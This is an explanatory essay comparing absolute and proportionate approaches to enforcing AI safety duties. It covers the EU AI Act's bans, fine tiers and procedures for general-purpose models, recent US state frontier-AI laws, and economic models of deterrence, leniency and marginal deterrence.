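# Proportionality versus absolute obligations in enforcing AI safety requirements

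## What do "absolute" and "proportionate" mean in safety law?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place safety duties on the companies that build and use AI systems, and give public authorities the power to enforce them. An absolute obligation is a duty that a company must meet whatever the cost, effort or circumstances. Proportionality is the legal principle that a measure or penalty must not exceed what its purpose and the gravity of the breach justify. A single law can contain both, because how strictly a duty binds is a separate decision from how severely to respond to a breach, although people who argue about AI enforcement tend to treat the two as opposed.

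Much of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law sets its own threshold for which companies qualify. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, and other firms build it into their own products. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra safety duties on developers of the most capable of these models, which it classes as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A regulator that suspects a breach can usually request information, order a correction, impose a fine or have the product withdrawn from the market.

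### One early release, four choices

Suppose a law requires frontier developers to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release. One developer releases a model on schedule with one test unfinished. It completes the test nine days later and finds nothing alarming, and nobody has been harmed. Whether the developer faces a large fine, a warning or no penalty depends on four choices that lawmakers can make separately.

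"Absolute" can describe what a duty demands. If the law forbids release until every listed test is complete, the duty is absolute, and a developer that releases earlier has broken it. If the law requires reasonable or appropriate testing, the duty is qualified, and cost and circumstances help determine whether the developer broke it. A court would then consider the purpose of the missing test and how much a delay would have cost. Safety codes often contain both kinds of duty. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, explains in its *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2015) that some of the duties it enforces are "specific and absolute", while others require only what is "reasonably practicable", which means weighing the risk against the cost of averting it.

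Testing suits absolute wording because an inspector can check it with a yes or a no. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make this point about the AI Act's process rules in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study from the Microsoft-funded Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London. They warn that following such rules improves safety only if the regulator correctly predicted which processes would prevent harm. An absolute duty to test applies even if the regulator chose the wrong test.

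Liability may also depend on fault. If an outside laboratory had wrongly told the developer that the last test was complete, the developer would still have broken an absolute obligation, but it might have done nothing blameworthy. Under a fault-based rule, the authority must show that the developer broke the rule deliberately or carelessly, whereas strict liability requires no such proof.

Lawyers in different countries use these words differently, which causes much confusion. Libman (2026), a Canadian judge, describes strict liability as a "halfway house" that the Supreme Court of Canada introduced for regulatory offences in *R v Sault Ste Marie*. The prosecution must prove the forbidden act, but the defendant can avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care. Lawyers call this defence due diligence. Canadian courts use "absolute liability"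 only for offences where proof of the act is enough to convict, however much care the defendant took. Both Canadian categories are strict liability in the wider sense, because the prosecution doesn't have to prove fault in either. Absolute liability concerns the defences open to the accused, whereas an absolute obligation concerns what the company had to do.

A due-diligence defence brings an absolute obligation close to a qualified duty, since either way the parties argue about whether the company did enough. But in the Canadian scheme the company has to prove that it did enough. The developer that relied on a false report from a reputable laboratory might be able to prove this, but the one that knew the test was still running could not.

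Lawmakers must also decide whether the regulator has to respond to a breach. A mandatory response is an action, such as a shutdown, that the law requires once a stated condition arises. Enforcement discretion is a regulator's power to choose whether and how to act on a breach. A statute could require the regulator to pull every incompletely tested model from the market, or it could let the regulator decide that no correction is needed because the test has since been finished.

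European data-protection law allows the second conclusion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Personal data protection* (2024), a press release on the *Land Hessen* judgment, describes a case in which an employee of a German savings bank repeatedly looked up a customer's data without authority. The bank disciplined her, obtained her written assurance that she had not copied or shared the data, and notified the data-protection commissioner, who took no corrective action. The customer went to court to make the commissioner fine the bank. The judges held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not oblige an authority to use its corrective powers after every established breach. The authority may decline to act where action is unnecessary to remedy the shortcoming and ensure full enforcement, for instance where the company ended the breach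 and prevented a repeat as soon as it found out. But it must still secure a consistent and high level of protection through strong enforcement. The judges left the German court to decide whether the commissioner had stayed within these limits.

Finally, penalties can be flat or graded. A flat penalty is the same for every breach of a rule. Under graded enforcement, the response and the penalty depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the breach, so running one test nine days late would bring a smaller penalty than releasing a model with no testing.

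A lorry driver's case shows how much these choices can differ. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Márton Urbán v Vám- és Pénzügyőrség Észak-alföldi Regionális Parancsnoksága* (2012) arose from a roadside check in Hungary in March 2009. Officers examined 15 discs from the driver's tachograph, which records driving time, and found that one lacked the closing odometer reading. A decree fixed the fine for any breach of the rules on record sheets at 100,000 forints, then about €332 and close to an average month's net pay. Officials could not reduce it, even though the missing figure appeared on the bill of lading.

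The judges accepted strict liability because the duty was precise, liability without fault encouraged drivers to comply, and road safety was a public interest that could justify it. They rejected the flat fine because it was the same for every breach, however serious. Under their test, a penalty must be appropriate and necessary for the law's aims, the authority must choose the least onerous of several suitable measures, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aims. Hungary had by then replaced the decree with a graded scale that set the fine for comparable omissions at 30,000 forints.

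*Urbán* is a difficult precedent for anyone who wants flat fines in European AI law, though it may not rule them out. The driver's omission was minor, and the EU regulation behind the case expressly required proportionate penalties. A fixed fine for one narrow and grave breach, such as releasing a model without any of the required testing, would avoid the objection that it treats trivial and serious breaches alike. It would still be open to the other objection, that officials could not consider the circumstances of each case.

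### How the choices combine

With two settings for each of the four choices, there are sixteen possible combinations. Strictness on one choice doesn't require strictness on the others, and assuming that it does is the most common mistake. For instance, an absolute obligation can carry a graded penalty. In the example, the early release is clearly a breach, but the fine could be small because the gap was short and the result was clean. HSE openly follows this pattern, and its inspectors apply proportionality to both absolute and qualified duties, considering how far a company fell short and how much risk it created.

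A qualified duty can also be paired with a mandatory response. HSE's own policy requires it to investigate all work-related deaths, including those where the duty in question is qualified, though the decision to prosecute still involves judgement. The AI Act contains a clearer example, which applies to companies that use high-risk AI systems. Reed and colleagues classify most of these users' duties, such as assigning competent staff to oversee the system, as duties of care. But they treat the duty to suspend the system as absolute. A user with reason to consider that risks may exist must stop using it. Deciding whether such a reason exists takes judgement, but once it does, the user must stop regardless of the cost.

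A regulator may even have the power to stop an activity when nobody has broken a rule. An HSE inspector, for example, can issue a prohibition notice on finding a risk of serious personal injury. This matters for dangerous AI models because there may be a strong case for halting a model's release but a weak one for punishing its developer.

### Proportionate rules and proportionate enforcement

"Proportionate" has more than one meaning. Applied to writing rules, it means heavier duties for riskier systems. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* sorts the Act's rules into four tiers. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk systems, such as software that sifts job applications or scores credit, can be sold subject to extensive controls. Chatbots mainly have to disclose that they are machines, and spam filters have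 no duties under the Act.

Within the high-risk tier, providers must reduce residual risk, the danger that remains after safeguards, to an acceptable level. Teichmann connects this with the safety-regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company keeps adding safeguards until the burden of the next one would grossly outweigh its benefit. So deciding what the duty requires, before anyone has broken it, involves weighing danger against burden.

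In enforcement, proportionality concerns what happens after a breach. Under the GDPR, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) sets out, authorities can issue warnings, reprimands, compliance orders, bans on processing data and fines. When deciding whether to fine a company and how much, they must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional or negligent, what the company did to limit the damage, its earlier record, its cooperation and whether it reported itself. The AI Act also grades its fines.

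A law can be proportionate in its rules and rigid in its enforcement, or the reverse. Hungary's fine was rigid in enforcement although the missing odometer reading mattered very little. The AI Act's bans result from a proportionality judgement, since on Teichmann's account they cover risks that no reasonable mitigation could make acceptable. That judgement does not determine the fine for breaking a ban. The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public also has exceptions for a few situations, under tests of necessity and proportionality. Red lines are proposed bans on an AI capability, behaviour or use that no expected benefit can override. Anyone who proposes one still has to say what should happen to a developer that crosses it.

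The developer in the example must run its test only because its model is powerful enough to fall under the rule. Even if lawmakers took the danger into account when they wrote the rule, the regulator still has reason to weigh it in each case. The rule classifies developers by their models, and breaches by developers in the same class can differ enormously.

### How absolute duties soften in practice

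An obligation can also be absolute in the statute but less strict when a regulator enforces it. Reed and colleagues argue that this has happened to data protection. The GDPR requires companies to achieve outcomes, such as processing data lawfully and fairly, and to be able to demonstrate that they do. On paper, the reason for a failure is irrelevant. A company that chooses to use an AI system is responsible for what the system does with personal data, because that choice is a decision about how and why to process the data. The Dutch tax authority argued otherwise after its scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It said that no human had decided to discriminate and that officials had merely used a model they understood poorly, but the Dutch data-protection authority rejected the argument.

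Reed and colleagues find that regulators soften absolute obligations later, when they apply them. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies then state or imply that a company which followed the guidance will only have to correct its practices for the future. Regulators mainly ask companies for a good governance system, meaning procedures to identify risks, install safeguards, watch for failures and correct them. No such system prevents every failure, so a regulator that has asked for one will struggle to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. Reed and colleagues conclude that these practices together lower the required standard to something like "due diligence", which is more demanding than reasonable care and skill but well short of absolute.

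The argument is plausible, but it rests on the wording of policies and reasoning about incentives, not on a count of cases in which regulators let companies off. The quoted policy, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), only partly supports it. The ICO promises to take self-reporting and strong accountability arrangements into account, but reserves the right to use its most significant powers immediately in serious or high-risk cases. A company could follow the guidance and still not be safe.

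European judges have since built some of the softening into the law itself, at least for fines. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Berlin data-protection authority had fined a property company €14,385,000 for intentionally failing to make it possible to delete tenants' data regularly. According to *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines* (Pingen, 2024), the judges ruled that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A blameless company can therefore breach the GDPR without risking a fine. The regulation's wording on compliance orders contains no such condition, so the authority could still order the company to change its practices.

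Of the four choices, regulators relaxed the response and the penalty, while judges added a fault requirement for fines. The wording of the GDPR's duties stayed the same. For a company deciding how much to spend on compliance, it may hardly matter whether the duty or its consequences changed, since the company will plan around the consequences it expects. If the regulator's guidance made a sound testing programme grounds for leniency, our early-releasing developer might think launching nine days too soon was a risk worth taking, whatever the statute required.

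## How do AI laws grade duties and fines today?

Under the EU's AI Act, the four choices differ for banned practices, AI systems and general-purpose models. American states have written laws that apply only to frontier developers and carry much smaller fines. In both places, the rules that sound strictest leave more room for judgement than they appear to.

### The European bans

Article 5 of the AI Act lists AI systems that nobody may sell or use in the European Union. The list includes social scoring systems, systems that manipulate people or exploit their age, disability or poverty, software that predicts crimes solely from a person's profile, and software that builds face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

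These bans are all absolute, but some require judgement to decide whether a breach has happened. Manipulation, for example, is a breach only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The ban on live facial recognition by police has the longest exceptions. Officers may use it in public places to look for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. These exceptions narrow the ban in advance, so a force that uses the technology outside them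 can't defend itself by showing that the use led to an arrest.

In July 2026, the European Union added two more bans through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It is aimed at "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The second covers child sexual abuse material.

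How strictly the new bans apply to providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, depends on a system's purpose. Providers may not sell a system whose purpose is to produce the prohibited material. A general image generator breaks the ban only if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that a user can obtain without significant technical modification, and if the system also lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and correct any misuse that comes to light.

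So each ban contains a qualified duty. The regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The binding text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it, which sounds stricter. Companies and regulators will probably argue over the difference, because a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts still lets through 1,000 in every million.

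Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, break the new bans only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the material, so accidental generation doesn't count. For them, fault is part of the definition of the breach. Testers who check a model's defences by trying to make it produce child abuse material can rely on an exception where national law provides one.

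EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the new bans and should have used the Act's existing procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. EDRi also objects that companies may still export systems that the Act bans inside the EU. The procedural complaint has little bearing on whether the safeguards test will work. The export gap matters more here because it limits even the Act's most absolute duties to the European market.

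### What happens after a breach

National authorities enforce many of the rules on AI systems. The July amendments give the European Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which will normally include a frontier developer's own chatbot. The office also supervises AI within the largest online platforms and search engines.

For these systems, the European Union has made part of its response to violations mandatory. When the AI Office finds a breach, it must adopt and publish a decision recording it and, where relevant, order the company to comply within a reasonable period. But the office can choose whether to add a fine.

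The obligation to act arises only at the end of a process that the AI Office largely controls. The AI Office decides whether to open an investigation, during which the company can offer commitments to fix the problem. It may make those commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action, without finding a breach. If the company breaks its commitments, the AI Office can reopen the case.

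A company that ignores an order faces a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover. The AI Office can also recover the full cost of its enforcement work from a company that has broken the rules.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for breaches involving AI systems, in three tiers:

| Breach | Fixed maximum | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
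|---|---|---|
| Article 5 bans | €35 million | 7% |
| Most other duties that the article lists | €15 million | 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The amendments extended the lower figure to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, but only for the bottom two tiers. A small mid-cap that sells a nudification app can therefore be fined up to €35 million, even if 7% of its turnover is far less.

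These figures are maximums. Authorities choose a lower amount after considering matters such as the gravity and duration of the breach, the company's size, its cooperation and any earlier fines. Penalties must also be proportionate.

It is less clear whether a blameless company can receive such a fine. Article 99 lists intent and negligence among the factors that affect the amount, but doesn't expressly require either for a fine. The GDPR has a similar list, but the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* that authorities may fine only intentional or negligent infringements. European judges could well read the AI Act the same way.

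Many of the duties in the middle tier don't apply yet. The amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including the deployer's duty to suspend a risky system, because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

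### Duties for the most capable models

The early release in the previous section would fall under a different part of the Act. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains that a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. Floating-point operations are the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and regulators count them as a rough measure of a model's power. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

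Article 55 gives developers of these models four extra duties. The first two appear in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. A developer must evaluate its model with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The other two are to track and report serious incidents and to provide adequate cybersecurity.

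These duties mix absolute and qualified elements. A developer that carries out no evaluation has plainly broken the first duty, whatever the evaluation would have cost. But the article doesn't specify which tests to run or how far a developer must reduce each risk. If a developer released a model nine days before the last test finished, the Commission would have to show a breach by arguing that the state of the art required that test, or that the developer couldn't properly assess the risks without it. The developer would reply that its other tests were enough.

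A code of practice supplies some of the missing detail, and developers may use it to show that they comply. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of compliance, so the burden of proof falls on the company, as it does in the Canadian due-diligence defence. Following the code does not guarantee safety from enforcement. The recitals to the July amendments state that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity. A European standard does create that presumption.

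The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. By then, the duties had applied to newly released models for a year, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with the Act, or to reduce systemic risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are requests, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments.

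The choice of response therefore rests with the Commission. No particular kind of breach obliges it to withdraw a model, and no listed capability triggers a shutdown. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. The firm also notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU's fundamental-rights agency have called for strong enforcement, and finds it hard to predict which approach will prevail.

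If the AI Office finds that a developer's chatbot breaks the Act, it must record the breach in a formal decision. But the Commission has no equivalent duty when it concludes that the model underneath the chatbot breaks Article 55, although the model may be the source of the danger.

### Fault and the size of the fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026), an official copy of the Act's amended text, allows the Commission to fine a model developer only if it finds that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently". A developer might therefore avoid a fine if it released a model because a reputable laboratory had wrongly reported a test as complete. It could still have to correct the problem, since Article 93 contains no fault condition.

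The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum is the same whether a model developer breaks a safety duty, withholds documents, gives misleading answers, refuses access to its model or ignores a corrective measure. For AI systems, however, misleading the authorities carries a lower maximum fine than breaking most safety rules. The Act's drafters may have thought obstruction especially serious where the regulator depends on the developer for most of what it knows, though the shared maximum may only reflect a shorter article.

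When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, with due regard to proportionality and appropriateness. It must also consider any commitments the developer made in a structured dialogue or a code of practice. Going nine days without one test and then getting a clean result would be a brief breach of low gravity. An unapologetic decision to skip all testing could lead to a fine near the ceiling.

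The ceiling works very differently for large and small developers, as a calculation from the two figures shows:

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €20 million | €600,000 | €15 million | 75% |

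The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with turnover of up to €500 million and rises with turnover above that, so the smallest developers risk losing the largest share of their turnover.

Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, gives small companies no relief. Under Article 99, small businesses face the lower of two maximum fines, and the July amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps only within that article. A developer with €100 million in turnover and few enough staff to count as a small mid-cap would face a maximum fine of €3 million for breaking an ordinary duty about an AI system, but €15 million for a breach involving its general-purpose model.

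This affects more companies than just those above the systemic-risk threshold. Article 101 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and the Commission's guidelines set the threshold for such models at 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk figure. A small firm can cross the lower threshold. The Commission would have to keep any fine proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it, but the firm can't know in advance how far either will take its size into account.

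The ceilings also rank breaches by severity. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.4 billion for selling a banned social-scoring system, but at most €600 million for releasing a frontier model without any safety evaluation. This ranking is hard to defend if one thinks the untested model could cause a catastrophe. It makes more sense if the higher tier is meant for conduct that lawmakers condemn outright, and the lower one for useful products that a company has handled badly.

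### The procedure for fining a developer

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the steps from a suspected violation to a fine. It came into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the European Commission's enforcement powers began.

An investigation may start with an evaluation of the model. The Commission can demand access to the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and can ask for every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It may also require the developer to switch off logging so the company can't watch what the evaluators do. Outside experts can do the evaluation if they are independent of the developer.

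The Commission may then open proceedings but does not have to. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The developer can see the evidence against it, but only its outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted file. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

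These safeguards take time, and a dangerous model can spread in days. In urgent cases, the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

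The second condition distinguishes this power from a British prohibition notice, which requires no breach. If a developer has completed every test that the state of the art requires, and a danger emerges that no test was designed to find, the Commission could not use this interim power without at least an arguable breach. It might find one in the duty to mitigate systemic risks, because that duty is broadly worded. The Commission could also restrict the model under Article 93, but it may first need to evaluate the model.

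### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws build on developers' own promises. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares six state bills with the EU's code of practice and two sets of voluntary or industry proposals. All of them call for developers to write a safety framework, assess and reduce their models' risks, and publish the framework, often with redactions. The more demanding state proposals failed, while bills closer to what companies already did became law.

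California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, grades duties by training compute and company revenue. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

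SB 53's duties to publish and report are absolute in form, with deadlines that officials can easily check. The duty to follow the framework is also absolute, but the company writes the framework itself. If our developer that released early had promised to finish every test before launch, it would have broken Californian law. If it had promised only "appropriate" testing, it could argue that it had kept its word. SB 53 thus gives cautious companies a reason to write vague frameworks, although the statute specifies the subjects a framework must address and the public can read the result.

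A breach of SB 53 can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and is not required to. When a developer misses a report or fails to follow its own framework, the penalty clause doesn't require proof of intent or negligence. The rule against misleading statements is more lenient because it exempts some statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. In terms of the four choices, SB 53 combines largely absolute duties and strict liability with enforcement discretion and graded fines.

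New York came closer to banning dangerous releases. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths. This duty was qualified, because someone would have had to decide which risks were reasonable, but it would have given the attorney general grounds to stop a release, which SB 53 doesn't expressly provide.

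Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature appear to have removed the ban when they rewrote the Act after she signed it that December. CSIS describes the signed Act as much lighter than SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and says it requires disclosure of basic precautions against catastrophe. An early provision for compulsory outside evaluation was also dropped after fierce opposition. The Act still sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting an incident, at 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the June 2025 version. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

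Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS counts among the recently approved bills, requires frontier developers to use third-party evaluators. California and New York gave up that requirement and only ask developers to disclose whether they used one. An official can easily check whether a developer hired an evaluator, but it is harder to tell whether the evaluator had enough access and independence to find anything.

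SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, and CSIS calls this "kill switch" one of the bill's most controversial provisions. The three newer state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, do not include this requirement.

Congress could replace these state rules. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a light national framework that would override state AI laws, and an executive order in June set up only voluntary testing before release. A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner followed in September. Unless Congress passes a federal law, the binding penalties for frontier developers in the United States are mainly in state law.

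Those penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that might pay them. For a developer that only just meets SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, and $1 million is about 0.005% of that. California would have to prove about 600 separate violations by a company that size, and win the maximum penalty for each, to reach the EU's ceiling for a single fine, which is 3% of revenue.

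The attorney general might raise the total fine somewhat by counting each missed duty, or each model, as a separate violation, since SB 53 doesn't define "violation" precisely. A developer may also worry more about the publicity, or about victims using the case in a claim for damages, than about the fine. But if the fine is the only consequence, a judge who grades it by severity can only set it between zero and half an hour of the developer's revenue.

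## Why scale enforcement to the violation?

The main arguments for graded penalties are that they deter the worst conduct better, that they help regulators get information, and that courts require them. Defenders of graded enforcement also have to explain how large fines should be, because a maximum fine worth half an hour's revenue will deter few developers, however carefully a judge grades it.

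### How large must a fine be?

Economists usually start from a model that Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Suppose an offender gains an amount *g* and faces a probability *p* of having to pay a fine *f*. A company that cares only about its average profit will value the offence at *g* − *pf*, so breaking the rule doesn't pay if

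*p* × *f* > *g*

In words, the probability of detection times the fine must exceed the gain.

California's SB 53 probably fails this test for the largest developers. If the state detected half of all breaches and always won the maximum penalty of $1 million, a developer would expect to pay $500,000 per breach. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it would gain from a breach if launching early added even 1% of one day's revenue, about $550,000, to its profits.

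Taken alone, however, Becker's condition supports heavy fines and gives no reason to grade them, because one enormous fine for every breach would satisfy it. Detection is expensive because the state has to pay for investigators and courts, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing, since the state gains what the offender loses. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money by cutting the probability of detection to almost zero and raising the fine to compensate.

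Becker saw limits to this, since judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh, and offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the fine. Like judges and juries, a regulator whose only sanction would ruin a company may be reluctant to use it over one late test.

Becker also counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, to be weighed against the harm. Stigler (1974) doubted this in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a 1970 essay, and asked what evidence shows that society values what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. Becker's approach fits AI rules better than it fits arson, because the public may benefit from a useful model that its developer released too soon. But a regulator who accepts this approach will treat some fines as the price of a breach, which supporters of absolute obligations reject.

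### Leaving a company something to lose

Stigler's main contribution was a reason to scale penalties to the offense. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he wrote, the thief might as well take $5,000. Marginal deterrence is the extra punishment an offender can expect for doing something worse. Without it, a penalty may discourage people from offending, but it gives those who have already started no reason to stop.

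Suppose our developer launches a model believing that testing is complete, then finds that one test is still running. The early launch has earned it €8 million. It can suspend the model until the test ends and leave its records as they are, or it can falsify the records and keep selling, which earns another €50 million. In either case, the regulator has a 0.5 probability of discovering the breach.

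The table compares a flat fine of €140 million with a graded scheme that fines the developer €20 million for the early launch alone and €140 million if it also conceals the launch. All figures are in millions of euros.

| What the developer does | Gain | Expected flat fine | Expected graded fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches early, keeps honest records | 8 | 70 | 10 |
| Launches early, falsifies records | 58 | 70 | 70 |

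Under the flat fine, the developer expects to pay €70 million whatever it does next. Falsifying the records costs it nothing extra and earns €50 million, so a company that cares only about profit will do it. Under the graded scheme, falsifying adds €60 million to the expected fine, which is more than the €50 million it earns, so the company would expect to lose money by doing it. The lower fine still discourages companies from launching early on purpose, since they would expect to pay €10 million for a gain of €8 million.

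The objection is that this last margin is very thin. An early launch with honest records loses money under the flat fine if the regulator detects more than about 6% of breaches, but under the graded scheme only if it detects more than 40%. Nobody knows what share of AI breaches goes undetected, so a legislature that relies on the lower fine could easily misjudge that share and deter nobody.

The flat fine's advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because a company that breaks a rule on purpose will probably also plan to hide the breach. Both schemes fine that company €140 million. If the true detection rate were 30%, the company would expect to pay €42 million for a gain of €58 million, so neither scheme would deter it.

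The lower fine could also be raised without making concealment profitable, as long as the gap between the two fines in this example is more than €100 million. Fines of €100 million and €210 million would meet that condition and would discourage deliberate early launches at any detection rate above 8%. Both fines can only be raised so far, because some harms are larger than any company could pay for, and a court might think €100 million too much for a test that finished nine days late.

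The example also assumes that concealment leaves the chance of detection unchanged, which favours the regulator. If falsifying the records cut that chance to 0.25, the higher fine would have to exceed €240 million. Stigler expected the chance of punishment to rise with the gravity of the crime, because the state pursues serious offenders more persistently. This could create some marginal deterrence even under a flat fine, but the regulator would have to discover about 86% of the cover-ups to make them unprofitable, which is unlikely when the offence is hiding the evidence.

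The AI Act does poorly by this standard. Its maximum fine for misleading the authorities about an AI system is lower than its maximum for most safety breaches, so a company that already expects a large fine for a breach risks a much smaller fine by lying about it. A developer of a general-purpose model faces the same maximum for both, so if it already expects a fine near that maximum, it has little more to lose by lying unless the Commission fines it separately for the lie.

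Later economists found that penalties should not always rise in step with harm. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, modelled an authority that monitors every level of an activity equally but can vary how often it prosecutes and how severely it punishes. They concluded that expected penalties for less harmful acts should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. For more harmful acts, whether penalties should rise by more or less than the harm depends on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. Their result supports ignoring trivial lapses, but it doesn't settle how steeply a legislature should raise fines for dangerous ones.

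### Paying for information

A regulator's chance of detecting a breach depends heavily on what companies disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry. It recommends that governments set up systems for reporting harmful events after a model's release, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious one.

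Companies have a reason to stay silent if reporting a breach leads to a fine. Assuming it won't falsify anything, the developer that launched early by accident expects to pay half of €20 million, or €10 million, if it says nothing. It would be worse off if it reported the breach and paid the full €20 million, so it will report only if the regulator fines companies that come forward less than €10 million.

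The discount can also be too generous. If the regulator charged less than €8 million, companies could launch early on purpose, report themselves and still profit. A fine of €9 million avoids both problems, because the developer would rather pay it than stay silent but would have been better off following the rule.

More generally, the reduced fine has to be lower than *p* × *f*, the expected fine for staying silent, and higher than *g*, the gain from the breach. Both conditions can hold only if *p* × *f* exceeds *g*, which is Becker's condition again. In practice the discount may have to be larger, because a report can also bring bad publicity, lawsuits and an order to withdraw the model.

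The main weakness of the information argument is that it depends on the regulator being able to find breaches without the developer's help. If the regulator would discover only one breach in ten by itself, silence would cost the developer €2 million on average. Any fine low enough to encourage reporting would then make deliberate breaches profitable. Leniency works best when the regulator could have found the problem anyway, but AI regulators may want it because they couldn't. Protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators access, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, would help by raising the chance of detection without the developer's cooperation.

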